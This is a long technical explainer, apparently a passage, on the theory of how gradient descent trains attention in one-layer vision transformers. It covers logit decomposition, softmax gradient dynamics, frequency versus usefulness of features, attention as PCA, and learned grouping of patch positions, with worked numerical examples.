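# How gradient descent shapes attention and feature correlations in transformers trained on image patches

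## What is a transformer on patches, and what changes in it during training?

A vision transformer is a neural network that splits an image into small square patches and combines them through an operation called attention. For every pair of patches, attention computes a weight that determines how much of one patch goes into the network's updated description of the other. The network computes these weights using matrices of numbers that start at random values or at zero, and training adjusts the matrices in many small steps to reduce the network's errors. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to derive mathematically which weights grow first, which grow later, and which stay near zero in simplified networks trained on simplified images.

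### From pixels to attention weights

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design, which cuts an image into a grid of equal squares called patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a trainable linear map turns into a vector called a token.

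Attention alone ignores the order of the patches, so shuffling them only shuffles the outputs in the same way. The network therefore adds a position vector to each patch, with one vector per grid cell, shared across all images. In the model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, these vectors were trainable and initially held no information about which cells were neighbours. After training, nearby cells had similar position vectors, as did cells in the same row or column.

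Write $X_p$ for the content vector of the patch at position $p$, and $e_p$ for the position vector. The network works with their sum, $h_p = X_p + e_p$. Three trainable matrices then produce three further vectors from each $h_p$: a query $W_Q h_p$, a key $W_K h_p$ and a value $W_V h_p$. The recipe for combining them dates from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer for machine translation. Take the dot product of patch $p$'s query with patch $q$'s key and divide by the square root of the key's dimension. The result is the attention logit $\ell_{pq}$. A function called the softmax turns the logits of patch $p$ into attention weights:

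$$a_{p\to q} = \frac{e^{\ell_{pq}}}{\sum_r e^{\ell_{pr}}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1 for each $p$. They depend only on differences between logits, and a logit larger by 1 gives a weight about 2.7 times as large. The new vector at position $p$ is the weighted average of all the values. *Attention Is All You Need* suggests but does not prove that, without the division by a square root, large dot products would push the softmax into regions where its gradients nearly vanish, and learning would stall.

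A real vision transformer repeats this many times. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained three sizes, with 12, 24 and 32 layers. Each layer has 12 to 16 attention operations ("heads") side by side, and there are further trainable networks between the attention layers.

### One layer, one matrix, one step

The theory keeps a single layer and a single head. In the version that Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, use for filling in missing patches, the query and key matrices merge into one attention matrix $Q = W_Q^\top W_K$, the square-root scaling drops out, and the value of a patch is simply its content:

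$$\ell_{pq} = h_p^\top Q\, h_q, \qquad F(X)_p = \sum_q a_{p\to q}\, X_q$$

Each patch outputs an attention-weighted average of patches, and $Q$ is the only thing training can change. (Several classification models also train output weights, which turn the average into a prediction.)

Training needs a loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient $\nabla L$ has one entry for each entry of $Q$ and gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that entry rose slightly. A gradient descent step moves every entry a little way against its gradient:

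$$Q^{(t+1)} = Q^{(t)} - \eta\, \nabla L\big(Q^{(t)}\big)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Huang and colleagues start from $Q = 0$, so all logits are zero, and with 196 patches each one gets a weight of 1/196, about half a percent. Any later differences between the patches' weights must come from the updates.

### The four blocks of a logit

Because each token is a sum of two vectors, the logit splits into four parts:

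$$\ell_{pq} = \underbrace{X_p^\top Q X_q}_{\text{content-content}} + \underbrace{e_p^\top Q X_q}_{\text{position-content}} + \underbrace{X_p^\top Q e_q}_{\text{content-position}} + \underbrace{e_p^\top Q e_q}_{\text{position-position}}$$

*Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (Ke, He and Liu, 2020) gives the same expansion for words in a sentence and uses "correlation" to mean the dot product of a query and a key. The vision theories also use the word this way. Unlike the correlation coefficient in statistics, this dot product is not limited to values between −1 and 1.

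A feature is a direction $v$ in patch space that stands for some visual content, such as fur or sky. With features in hand, the blocks give three kinds of learned correlation:

- The feature-feature correlation $v^\top Q v'$ is the amount by which a patch showing $v$ favours patches showing $v'$.
- The feature-position correlation $e_p^\top Q v$ is the amount by which the patch at position $p$, whatever it shows, favours patches showing $v$.
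- The position-position correlation $e_p^\top Q e_q$ is the amount by which position $p$ favours position $q$, whatever either shows.

In the remaining block, content-position, a patch with certain content attends more to a fixed place in the grid. The theories treated here don't give this block its own name, because their models omit it or make it zero. For instance, in masked reconstruction, Huang and colleagues set the masked patch to zero, so $X_p = 0$ and both blocks that begin with $X_p$ disappear from that patch's logits.

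Take an image of four patches, with fur at positions 1 and 2 and sky at positions 3 and 4. All feature and position vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. Suppose training has produced a $Q$ with four nonzero entries: a sky-sky correlation of 0.5, a correlation of position 3 with sky of 1.0, one of position 3 with fur of −0.5, and one of position 3 with position 4 of 0.5. The logits from position 3 are then:

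| To position | Content-content | Position-content | Content-position | Position-position | Logit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fur) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.046 |
| 2 (fur) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.046 |
| 3 (sky) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.343 |
| 4 (sky) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.565 |

The output at position 3 is about 91% sky and 9% fur. At the start of training, with $Q = 0$, it was half sky and half fur.

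If we swap the patches at positions 2 and 4 and keep $Q$ fixed, position 2 shows sky and its weight rises to 0.424, while position 4 shows fur and its weight falls to 0.095. The feature-based correlations move with the sky patch. The position-position correlation stays the same, which is why the fur at position 4 still gets more weight than the fur at position 1 (0.057). A network that groups patches by position alone will group them correctly only as long as the image content stays in the same positions.

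How much each block matters in a full-size network has to be measured, and it differs by domain. Ke and colleagues plotted the four blocks for a trained BERT, a language model, and found that the two mixed ones were nearly uniform. Since this meant that words and absolute positions were only weakly related, they removed both blocks. *DeBERTa* (2020), another language model, encodes relative distances instead of absolute positions, and it keeps the mixed blocks but drops position-position. In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022), Jelassi, Sander and Li kept only the position-position block in a small vision transformer and trained it on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell only from 71.9% to 68.9%. So attention in image classification can depend largely on where patches lie, though that network could still pass content along through its values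 and its other layers.

The expansion also assumes that position encodings are added to the patch embeddings. Many newer models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that relative position then multiplies the content terms instead of being added as a separate term. The theories below do not apply to rotary encodings without modification.

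### Correlation in the data, correlation in the matrix

"Feature correlation" can mean a regularity in the images, such as the fact that sky tends to fill the upper patches or that patches of the same animal tend to share its fur. It can also mean an entry of $Q$, such as $e_p^\top Q v$. The regularity exists before training and does not change, while the entry starts at zero.

Gradient descent links them, and with a merged $Q$ the link is short enough to write down. A small change in $Q$ alters the logit $\ell_{pq}$ in proportion to the product $h_p h_q^\top$. Let $g_{pq}$ be the rate at which the loss on a given image would fall if that logit rose; the softmax determines it. With orthogonal, unit-length vectors, one step changes the feature-position correlation by

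$$\Delta\big(e_p^\top Q v\big) = \eta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_q g_{pq}\, \langle X_q, v\rangle\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. Each term multiplies how useful more attention to patch $q$ would be by how strongly patch $q$ shows the feature.

Suppose every image contains two sky patches at positions other than 3. In 80% of images, position 3 also shows sky, and raising the logit of either sky patch lowers the loss at a rate of 0.1. In the other 20%, position 3 shows something else, and the same change raises the loss at a rate of 0.1. The entry grows by $\eta \times 2 \times (0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.1) = 0.12\,\eta$. If the split were even, the contributions would cancel and the entry would not change. A regularity in the data is therefore encoded in $Q$ only if it affects the loss. Common features that don't help with the task can be left out of $Q$ or get a negative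 entry.

### The images of the theory

To compute such averages exactly, theorists need images with a known distribution, and nearly all of them build theirs to the same pattern:

$$X_q = z_q\, v_{g(q)} + \xi_q$$

Each position $q$ belongs to a group $g(q)$. Patches in the same group share a feature $v_{g(q)}$, whose strength $z_q$ may vary from patch to patch, and each patch also contains random noise $\xi_q$. In classification, a few patches determine the label, and the others contain noise or misleading features.

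The variants are hard in different ways. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), every patch is a noisy copy of one of several patterns. The label depends on which of two particular patterns occurs more often in the image, so an image can contain evidence for the wrong label. This variant does not group positions. Jelassi and colleagues put the label's feature in every patch of one group and scatter the same feature, with random sign, over the remaining patches. Huang and colleagues give each image one large group with a global feature and several small groups with local features, and let the grouping vary between types of image.

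Real photographs share some of this. Many of their patches show much the same thing, which is why a network can guess a hidden one. The part that decides the label is often small, and the background can be misleading. Jelassi and colleagues give the example of a dog's nose against an uninformative background, and call their dataset an "extreme simplification" of real ones.

However, the theoretical models leave out a lot about real images. They assign each patch wholly to one group, although a real patch can contain the edge between fur and sky. Their groups are fixed or drawn from a limited set of layouts, so they don't capture the way real objects move around the frame and change size. The groups of Jelassi and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues may consist of patches scattered over the grid, so the proofs concern co-occurrence, not adjacency as such. The models also have no features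 made of other features, as a face is made of eyes and a mouth. The later layers of a deep network presumably deal largely with such composite features.

The task and data determine which block of the logit matters most. In *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) study when a vision transformer that overfits its training data still does well on new images.

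| What the theory explains | Block it tracks | Learned correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping of positions | Position-position | Position-position | Jelassi and colleagues |
| Finding label-relevant patches | Content-content | Feature-feature | Li and colleagues |
| Masked reconstruction | Position-content, with position-position alongside | Feature-position | Huang and colleagues |
| Contrastive training | Position-content | Feature-position | Huang and colleagues |
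| Signal against noise | Content-content | Feature-feature | Jiang and colleagues |

### Why the models are so small

The model has one layer because the layers of a deep network train at the same time, and each one changes the inputs of the next. Li and colleagues choose a shallow, one-head model to isolate self-attention, which they regard as the most critical component. Using one layer also helps because content and position are still separate parts of the token in the first layer. By the second layer, a patch's vector already contains a mixture of other patches, so the four blocks no longer have a clear interpretation.

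Orthogonal features keep the correlations from interfering with each other, so each correlation has its own equation. If the vectors for fur and sand instead had a dot product of 0.6, an update that raised a position's correlation with fur by 1 would also raise its correlation with sand by 0.6, even though sand played no part in the update. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) also assumes orthogonal features, and notes that without this assumption the ordering of features would depend on the covariance of the data instead of simply on their strength.

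The assumption is doubtful for real networks, most clearly for positions. Huang and colleagues require all position vectors to be orthogonal to each other, but in the models of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, the position vectors of neighbouring patches become similar during training. Orthogonality would also limit the number of features. Tokens in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' smallest model have 768 dimensions, so 196 orthogonal position vectors would leave room for at most 572 orthogonal features.

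The merged matrix $Q$ is the simplification with the most evidence against it. It makes the logit linear in the trainable quantity and lets training start from exactly zero. With separate query and key matrices, the gradient of each is proportional to the other, so if both started at zero, neither would change. Li and colleagues do keep the matrices separate, but they need an initial model that already maps the patterns close to orthogonal directions.

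However, merging the query and key matrices changes the path of training. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) prove in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* that if the two separate matrices start in balance, their product changes as a merged matrix would if its gradient were rescaled by the product's current state. Their formula implies that the product changes faster in directions where it is already strong. For the same gradient, a direction of strength 2 moves twenty times as fast as one of strength 0.1. This matters because the theories are about which correlations grow faster than others.

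Training the merged matrix can also lead to a different end point from training separate query and key matrices. According to *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024), training the merged matrix implicitly keeps down the sum of its squared entries, while training separate matrices keeps down the sum of their product's singular values, which favours a product of low rank, built from few directions. Real heads also have a hard limit on rank. In the 12-head model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, each head has queries and keys of 768/12 = 64 dimensions, so the product has rank at most 64, which is too low to represent an arbitrary table of correlations among 196 positions.

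More reassuringly, *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) shows that merged and separate matrices imply the same prior distribution over attention patterns when the token dimension is much larger than the number of tokens. But this Bayesian analysis covers which patterns are probable given the data, not how an optimiser reaches them. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) uses a merged matrix, but cites a comparison in linear attention (attention without the softmax) where the two choices led to markedly different training trajectories. The order in which a merged model learns its correlations is a reasonable hypothesis about the order in a real model, but the number of steps it needs is not a reliable estimate of how many a real model needs.

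Population loss is the average loss over the whole distribution of images, as if training data were unlimited. This removes chance differences between samples, so the symmetry of the synthetic images forces many entries of the attention matrix to be equal at every training step. Jelassi and colleagues can therefore track the whole matrix with a few numbers, and they then extend their result to finite samples. A network trained on the population loss has no particular images to memorise, so a theory of fitting noise cannot use this simplification.

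## Why do the first gradient steps favour some features over others?

Gradient descent computes every update to $Q$ from $g_{pq}$, the rate at which the loss falls as patch $p$'s logit for patch $q$ rises. The softmax gives $g_{pq}$ a simple form, which explains much of the order in which features gain attention.

### The update of one logit

Define the usefulness of patch $q$ to patch $p$ as the rate at which the loss falls as $p$ gives $q$ more weight:

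$$u_{pq} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{p\to q}} = -\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial F_p}\Big)^{\!\top} X_q$$

The second form holds when a patch's value is its content. Usefulness is then high if the content of $q$ points in the direction the output at $p$ should move to reduce the error.

Attention weights sum to 1, so raising one logit takes weight from every other patch. The derivative of the softmax is

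$$\frac{\partial a_{p\to r}}{\partial \ell_{pq}} = a_{p\to r}\big(\mathbf{1}[r=q] - a_{p\to q}\big)$$

With 16 patches under uniform attention, a small rise in one logit raises that patch's weight at a rate of 0.059 and lowers each of the other 15 weights at a rate of 0.004. To get the effect on the loss, multiply each change in weight by the usefulness of the patch concerned and add up:

$$g_{pq} = a_{p\to q}\,\big(u_{pq} - \bar u_p\big), \qquad \bar u_p = \sum_r a_{p\to r}\, u_{pr}$$

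A gradient step on the logit itself would therefore change it by $\eta$ times its attention weight times the gap between its usefulness and the attention-weighted average usefulness. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same formula for an attention head trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, though they give usefulness the opposite sign. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this formula has the form of a policy gradient in reinforcement learning, where an action becomes more likely if its reward is above average.

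The formula holds at every step of training, for any loss. Because it compares each patch with an average, adding the same amount to every patch's usefulness does not change $g_{pq}$, and the values of $g_{pq}$ for any one $p$ sum to zero. A useful patch can still lose attention if the patches already receiving attention are more useful.

### From one logit to a feature

Training changes $Q$, and one entry of $Q$ affects many logits. The feature-position correlation $e_p^\top Q v$ adds to the logit of every patch that shows $v$, so its update collects a contribution from each of them. If all patches showing $v$ do so at strength 1 and are equally useful, the update is

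$$\Delta\big(e_p^\top Q v\big) = \eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,s_v\,(u_v - \bar u_p)\,\big]$$

where $s_v$ is the total share of attention that $p$ gives to patches with the feature. Under uniform attention, $s_v$ is simply the fraction of patches that carry it.

In an example image of 16 patches, 8 carry feature A, 2 carry feature B, and 6 are blank and have a usefulness of zero. The table shows the updates for two cases, in units of $\eta$.

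| | Patches | Usefulness, case 1 | Update, case 1 | Usefulness, case 2 | Update, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 8 | 1 | 0.1875 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature B | 2 | 1 | 0.047 | 4 | 0.375 |
| Blank | 6 | 0 | −0.234 | 0 | −0.375 |

In case 1 the average usefulness is 10/16 = 0.625. Feature A gets 8/16 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.1875, four times as much as B. In case 2 the average rises to 1. Feature A is now exactly average and gets nothing, although it is as useful as before and covers half the image. (Blank patches have no feature, so no feature-position entry records their negative total. They lose attention only because other patches gain it.)

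Frequency matters here because patches that show the same feature contribute to the same entry of $Q$. In case 1, $g_{pq}$ is 0.023 for any single patch, whether it shows A or B, but A's correlation grows faster because eight patches contribute to it and only two contribute to B's. This sharing also favours content over position. A position-position correlation $e_p^\top Q e_q$ gets a contribution from only one patch per image, and if the features are placed at random, those contributions average to zero across images.

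Greater usefulness can easily outweigh frequency. Although A is four times as common as B, if A's usefulness is 1, B gets the larger update once its own usefulness passes about 1.8. When B's usefulness is above 4, A's update is negative.

### Consistency across images

Averaging over images can also reverse the order of two features, because a feature's losses in some images offset its gains in others. Suppose B's usefulness is 4 in 60% of images and −4 in the other 40%, while A's is always 1. In the images where B's usefulness is −4, the average usefulness is 0, so A gains 0.5 and B loses 0.5. Averaged over all images, A's update is 0.2 and B's is 0.025, so A grows eight times as fast.

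In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) prove which words the first gradient step favours in a text classifier. Their model has one attention layer, a fixed output vector, and a trainable vector (an embedding) for each word. The first step moves each word's embedding along the output vector in proportion to the word's number of occurrences in positive texts minus its number in negative texts. A word with 90 positive and 10 negative occurrences moves twice as far as one with 520 and 480, although it is a tenth as common. A word split evenly between the labels doesn't move, apart from a small error term. The step changes what each word contributes to the prediction, but it hardly changes the vector that directs attention.

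Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) study a setting closer to images in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*. They add a weak signal to a few randomly placed patches of each positive example and fill everything else with noise, which they compare to finding a lesion in a CT scan. The signal is much weaker overall than the noise, but it has the same direction in every positive example, whereas the noise is independent from patch to patch. They prove that two gradient steps are enough to clearly align the attention vector with the signal when the number of examples grows in proportion to the patch dimension.

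Very common features can even lose attention because they occur with several different outcomes. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Scan and Snap*, study a one-layer model that predicts the next word. Words that occur with only one possible next word gain attention, while a word that occurs with several, such as "the", loses it. They prove this loss for a single such word; with more than one, the result requires further conditions. Among the words specific to one prediction, the most frequent comes to dominate. Frequency therefore decides between equally informative features, but it doesn't make up for a feature being uninformative. The proofs assume very long texts, no information about word positions, and an output layer that learns much faster than attention.

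### Feedback and saturation

The attention weight is a factor in its own update, so a feature that gains attention gets larger updates, which increase its attention further. Continuing case 2 for several steps shows this effect. The learning rate is 1, usefulness stays fixed at 1 for A and 4 for B, and only the two feature-position correlations change.

| Steps taken | B's share of attention | Next change in B's correlation | Next change in A's correlation |
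|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | +0.375 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.172 | +0.488 | −0.076 |
| 2 | 0.261 | +0.665 | −0.185 |
| 3 | 0.431 | +0.857 | −0.292 |
| 4 | 0.672 | +0.786 | −0.260 |
| 5 | 0.833 | +0.504 | −0.148 |
| 6 | 0.897 | +0.338 | −0.091 |

B's updates more than double, then shrink as B comes to make up most of the average and its advantage over that average disappears. The first step doesn't change A, but A declines from the second step on because B's growing share raises the average above A's usefulness.

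The slowdown is harmless when attention has settled on the right patches, but a model whose attention settles early on the wrong ones can take a long time to correct it. If a patch of usefulness 4 has a weight of only 0.001 and all the others are useless, its $g_{pq}$ is 0.004. Under uniform attention over 16 patches, it would be 0.234, almost sixty times as large.

In a full transformer, gradient descent also trains the values, which adds another feedback loop. Agarwal and colleagues show that a patch's value changes to reduce the errors of the patches that attend to it, in proportion to how much each one attends. The value becomes more useful to those patches, so they attend to it more. Theories that fix the value to the patch's content omit this loop.

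Attention can also stop changing before the softmax saturates. In the model of Tian and colleagues, the output layer soon predicts so well that little error remains to change attention, and the leading word's advantage then grows only logarithmically. Attention looks frozen while still spread over several words. If the output layer learns faster, attention freezes earlier and stays more spread out. When Tian and colleagues trained one-layer and three-layer models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, attention in the first layer became sparse and then stopped changing.

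### Closed forms for the first steps

The examples so far take usefulness as given, but a model that also trains its values and output weights has to learn it. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) analyse this case for a language model in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*. Their transformer has any fixed number of attention layers, merged query-key matrices and relative position terms, and each word can attend only to itself and earlier words. All weights start at or near zero and train together by plain gradient descent on next-word prediction. For each group of weights, they find the leading term of the gradient, which dominates while the weights are still small.

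| Weights | First step at which they move, from zero | Size after $s$ steps | Statistic of the text that they store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights | 1 | $s\,\eta$ | Which word directly follows which |
| Values | 2 | $\binom{s}{2}\eta^2$ | Which words occur earlier in the text, combined with the above |
| Attention matrix | 3 | $\big(3\binom{s}{4}+2\binom{s}{3}\big)\eta^4$ | Which earlier words help predict the next one |

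The delay follows from the formula for one logit. When the output weights and values are zero, attending to one word instead of another doesn't change the prediction, so every word's usefulness is zero, as is its gap from the average. The output weights have to change before the values can, and the values have to change before attention can. Attention then catches up quickly because it grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of steps. Between steps 3 and 5, the output weights' coefficient grows by a factor of 1.7 and the attention matrix's by a factor of 17.5.

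The attention term also has the form $a(u - \bar u)$. At a position where the next word is "pond", an earlier word scores highly if it often occurs in the text before "pond", or before words that follow the same words as "pond" does. Im and colleagues subtract the average score over the $t$ available words and divide by $t$, which matches the formula because uniform attention gives each word a weight of $a = 1/t$. Frequent words have more influence on these scores because the statistics count occurrences.

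The proof covers very little training. In the main experiment, a three-layer model reads 200-word sequences from TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, at a learning rate of 0.005. With those settings, the theorem applies to only five steps, and its error bound for the attention matrix is much larger than the leading term. The evidence that the formula describes attention is therefore mostly empirical, and it is strong. Over 100 passes through the data, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998. At ten times the learning rate, it stayed above 0.7, while the loss fell from 8.00, the level of uniform guessing, to 5.35.

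But the early attention features contributed little to that model's predictions. When Im and colleagues removed the predicted component from the attention matrix of any one layer, the loss rose from 5.349 to at most 5.361. Removing it from the output weights raised the loss to 8.287.

The softmax formula also applies to images. The delay occurs in any image classifier whose values and output weights start near zero, but not in the masked-reconstruction model of Huang and colleagues, where the values are fixed and patches differ in usefulness from the first step. The order in which layers learn matters again when attention has to find the patches that determine a label. The word statistics have no direct counterpart, because an image has no next word and its patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary.

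### Attention as principal component analysis

Image features differ in strength as well as in frequency, and principal component analysis (PCA) combines the two in one number, the variance. PCA finds the directions along which data vary most. The first component is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and its eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. Maulen-Soto and Boyer (2026), in *Attention-based PCA*, prove that a simple attention layer learns this component when it trains to reconstruct its inputs.

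The tokens are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, so the only correlations are between coordinates within a token. The layer has no position vectors and uses each token itself as its value. A single trainable vector $\mu$ serves as both the query and key weights, so the logit between tokens $x$ and $x'$ is $\lambda\,(x^\top\mu)(\mu^\top x')$ with a fixed scale $\lambda$. The loss is the expected squared distance between each token and the layer's output for it.

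As the number of tokens goes to infinity, the softmax layer turns into a linear map, and the loss becomes

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - \lambda\,\big(2 - \lambda\,\mu^\top\Sigma\mu\big)\,\mu^\top\Sigma^2\mu$$

The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots$, must be distinct, and their eigenvectors are $u_1, u_2, \dots$. From almost every starting point, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps) converges to $\pm u_1/\sqrt{\lambda\sigma_1}$. The trained layer projects each token onto $u_1$ and discards the rest. The other eigenvectors are saddle points, where training can slow down but almost never converges. With a large but finite number of tokens, training converges to a point near the same solution.

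Early in training, while $\mu$ is small, the bracket in the loss is close to 2, and the flow is approximately $\dot\mu = 4\lambda\Sigma^2\mu$. The part of $\mu$ along $u_j$ therefore grows exponentially at the rate $4\lambda\sigma_j^2$. If one direction has twice the variance of another, the part of $\mu$ along it grows at four times the rate, so it grows 55-fold in the time the weaker part grows 2.7-fold. The same approximation holds for any token distribution with mean zero, Gaussian or not, because it also follows from expanding the softmax to first order.

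Variance also explains how a rare feature can grow faster than a common one. If a feature appears with random sign at strength $z$ in a fraction $f$ of patches, the variance along it is $f z^2$. A feature present in half the patches at strength 1 has variance 0.5, while one present in an eighth of them at strength 4 has variance 2 and grows sixteen times as fast.

Covariance differs from one real image to the next. Maulen-Soto and Boyer also study a version of this, in which each input has its own random covariance but, on average, these covariances share one direction with extra variance. Training on many such inputs finds the shared direction, which is another form of consistency across images.

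With one vector $\mu$, the layer learns only one principal component. It learns the second only if the researchers supply the first and restrict training to the directions orthogonal to it, so the result is narrower than the phrase "attention performs PCA" suggests. The result also depends on the reconstruction objective, which favours high-variance features whatever they represent. In classification, a high-variance background has no special value, and the order in which features are learned early on would depend on how much they help predict the label.

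### Where the first step misleads

The first step gives the initial speed of each correlation, and exponential growth can make a small early lead decisive or let a correlation that starts growing later overtake the others. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows a one-layer transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process where one symbol is much more common than the rest. The attention gradient is zero at the origin, so the first step can't be used to predict how attention will develop. Later the attention weights grow exponentially, and every symbol attends mainly to the most common one. That focus then weakens, because the growing attention weights change the embeddings and the rarer symbols stop favouring the common one. In an experiment where the most common symbol made up 75% of the data, every symbol's attention to it rose between steps 350 and 550,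 after which the other symbols' attention to it steadily fell.

The next stage of training in that model depends on differences in frequency between the rare symbols that are too small to matter at the start. If the rare symbols all have exactly the same frequency, the approximate dynamics near the stalling point don't distinguish between them. When Chen and colleagues give two rare symbols slightly different frequencies, a new direction appears and grows at a rate proportional to the difference. Models trained on WikiText and TinyStories went through similar rounds of focus and dilution.

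The sign of an early update can also be misleading, so a negative early correlation is weak evidence that a feature is useless. In the masked-reconstruction theory of Huang and colleagues, a masked patch in a small group first attends less to the image's global feature, while its correlation with the local feature it needs is still close to zero. In the three-head simulations of *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, one head gives a feature a negative value to cancel another head's stray attention, and the negative value fades once the stray attention does.

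Finally, a frequent feature gets a lot of attention before anything has been learned. Feature A had half the total in the 16-patch example at $Q = 0$. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports this pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with published training checkpoints. Early in training, a token type receives attention in proportion to how often it occurs. After accounting for frequency, a head's attention varies across types by a factor of only about 1.5, which random weights would also produce. By the end of training the factor exceeds 20, so most of the learned preference in these models develops well after the first steps. A network early in training can therefore attend mostly to common or simple features without gradient descent having favoured them. To show that it has, one has to compare the attention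 these features get with the share they would get under uniform attention.

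## How does attention learn which patch positions belong together?

A position-position correlation grows only if attention from one position to the other lowers the loss on average over all images. Jelassi and colleagues proved in 2022 that gradient descent can learn groups of related positions this way even when the only supervision is one label per image.

### A hidden grouping of positions

In their data model, the $P$ positions of the grid fall into groups of $C$ positions each. The grouping is the same in every image, and the network gets no information about it. Each image has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and a randomly chosen signal group. The patches contain a single feature $v$ and noise $\xi_q$:

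$$X_q = \begin{cases} y\,v + \xi_q & \text{if } q \text{ is in the signal group} \\ \delta_q\, v + \xi_q & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The random sign $\delta_q$ is +1 or −1 with probability $\kappa/2$ each, and 0 otherwise. The noise is orthogonal to $v$ and has about the same norm.

With 196 patches in 49 groups of 4 and $\kappa = 0.2$, an average image has 4 signal patches and about 38 stray patches that show the feature with a random sign. The strays' total has a standard deviation of 6.2, while the signal contributes only 4, so a classifier that adds up the feature over the whole image gets the label wrong about 26% of the time. A classifier that uses the groups can look for one whose four patches all show the feature with the same sign. Only about 0.5% of images contain a group of four strays that all have the wrong sign.

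The simplified transformer has a value vector $w$, which scores how strongly each patch shows the feature, and attention weights that depend only on position:

$$F(X) = \sum_{p} \phi\Big(P \sum_q a_{p\to q}\, \langle w, X_q\rangle\Big), \qquad \phi(x) = x^m + \nu x$$

Here $m \ge 3$ is odd, and $\nu$ is tiny. The predicted label is the sign of $F(X)$. Training changes $w$ and the logits between different positions, while each position's logit for itself stays fixed at a positive value.

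Jelassi and colleagues define patch association as a ranking in which each position's $C$ highest logits are for the positions in its own group. The definition doesn't require these positions to receive most of the attention.

### Useful, but not the only solution

A generalised linear model computes one weighted score per patch, adds the scores up and applies a function to the total. Jelassi and colleagues prove that any such model misclassifies at least 1/8 of the images. Their argument pairs a positive image with a negative one whose strays sum to $2C$ more, so that the feature has the same total in both. The two images are almost equally likely, because the total of the strays typically varies by much more than $2C$. A model that only receives the total has to give both images the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. (The pairing assumes that the model weights the feature equally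 at all positions. Favouring one group's positions would help only when the signal lies there.)

A transformer with uniform attention has the same limitation. Every position computes the same average, so $\phi$ acts on a single number that depends only on the total.

Grouped attention works because of the power in $\phi$. Suppose $m = 3$ and each position in the 196-patch example averages its own group. Leaving out constant factors, the four positions of the signal group each output 1, and their cubes add up to 4. In a group with a single stray, each position outputs 1/4, and the cubes add up to 1/16. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the total over the 48 other groups from 6.2 to about 1.4, while the signal's contribution stays at 4.

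However, a transformer can classify well even if positions don't attend most to their own groups. Jelassi and colleagues construct one where every position attends most to the next group in a cycle, so the positions of group 1 average group 2, those of group 2 average group 3, and so on. Each group still gets averaged, so the network classifies almost perfectly, even though no position's top $C$ logits include a member of its own group. Low loss therefore doesn't imply patch association. If training reliably produces patch association, the cause is the path gradient descent takes from its starting point.

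This counterexample proves that a network can classify well without patch association as defined. The cyclic network's attention still encodes the partition, though, so the counterexample doesn't prove that a network can classify well without any information about the groups.

### What separates the groups at the first step

The groups are interchangeable, and so are the positions within a group. At every point in training on the population loss, the 38,220 logits between different positions in the 196-patch example therefore take only two values, $\gamma$ for positions in the same group and $\rho$ for positions in different groups. The value vector starts in the direction of the feature $v$ and keeps that direction, so its strength $\alpha$ is enough to describe it. The analysis only needs to track $\gamma$, $\rho$ and $\alpha$.

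Both logits start at zero, and patch association requires $\gamma$ to rise above $\rho$. A small example shows what causes this rise. Sixteen patches form four groups of four, with no strays or noise, and the label is +1. The signal patches have a feature strength of 1, and the others have a strength of 0. Each position gives itself a weight of 0.25 and each of the other 15 a weight of 0.05.

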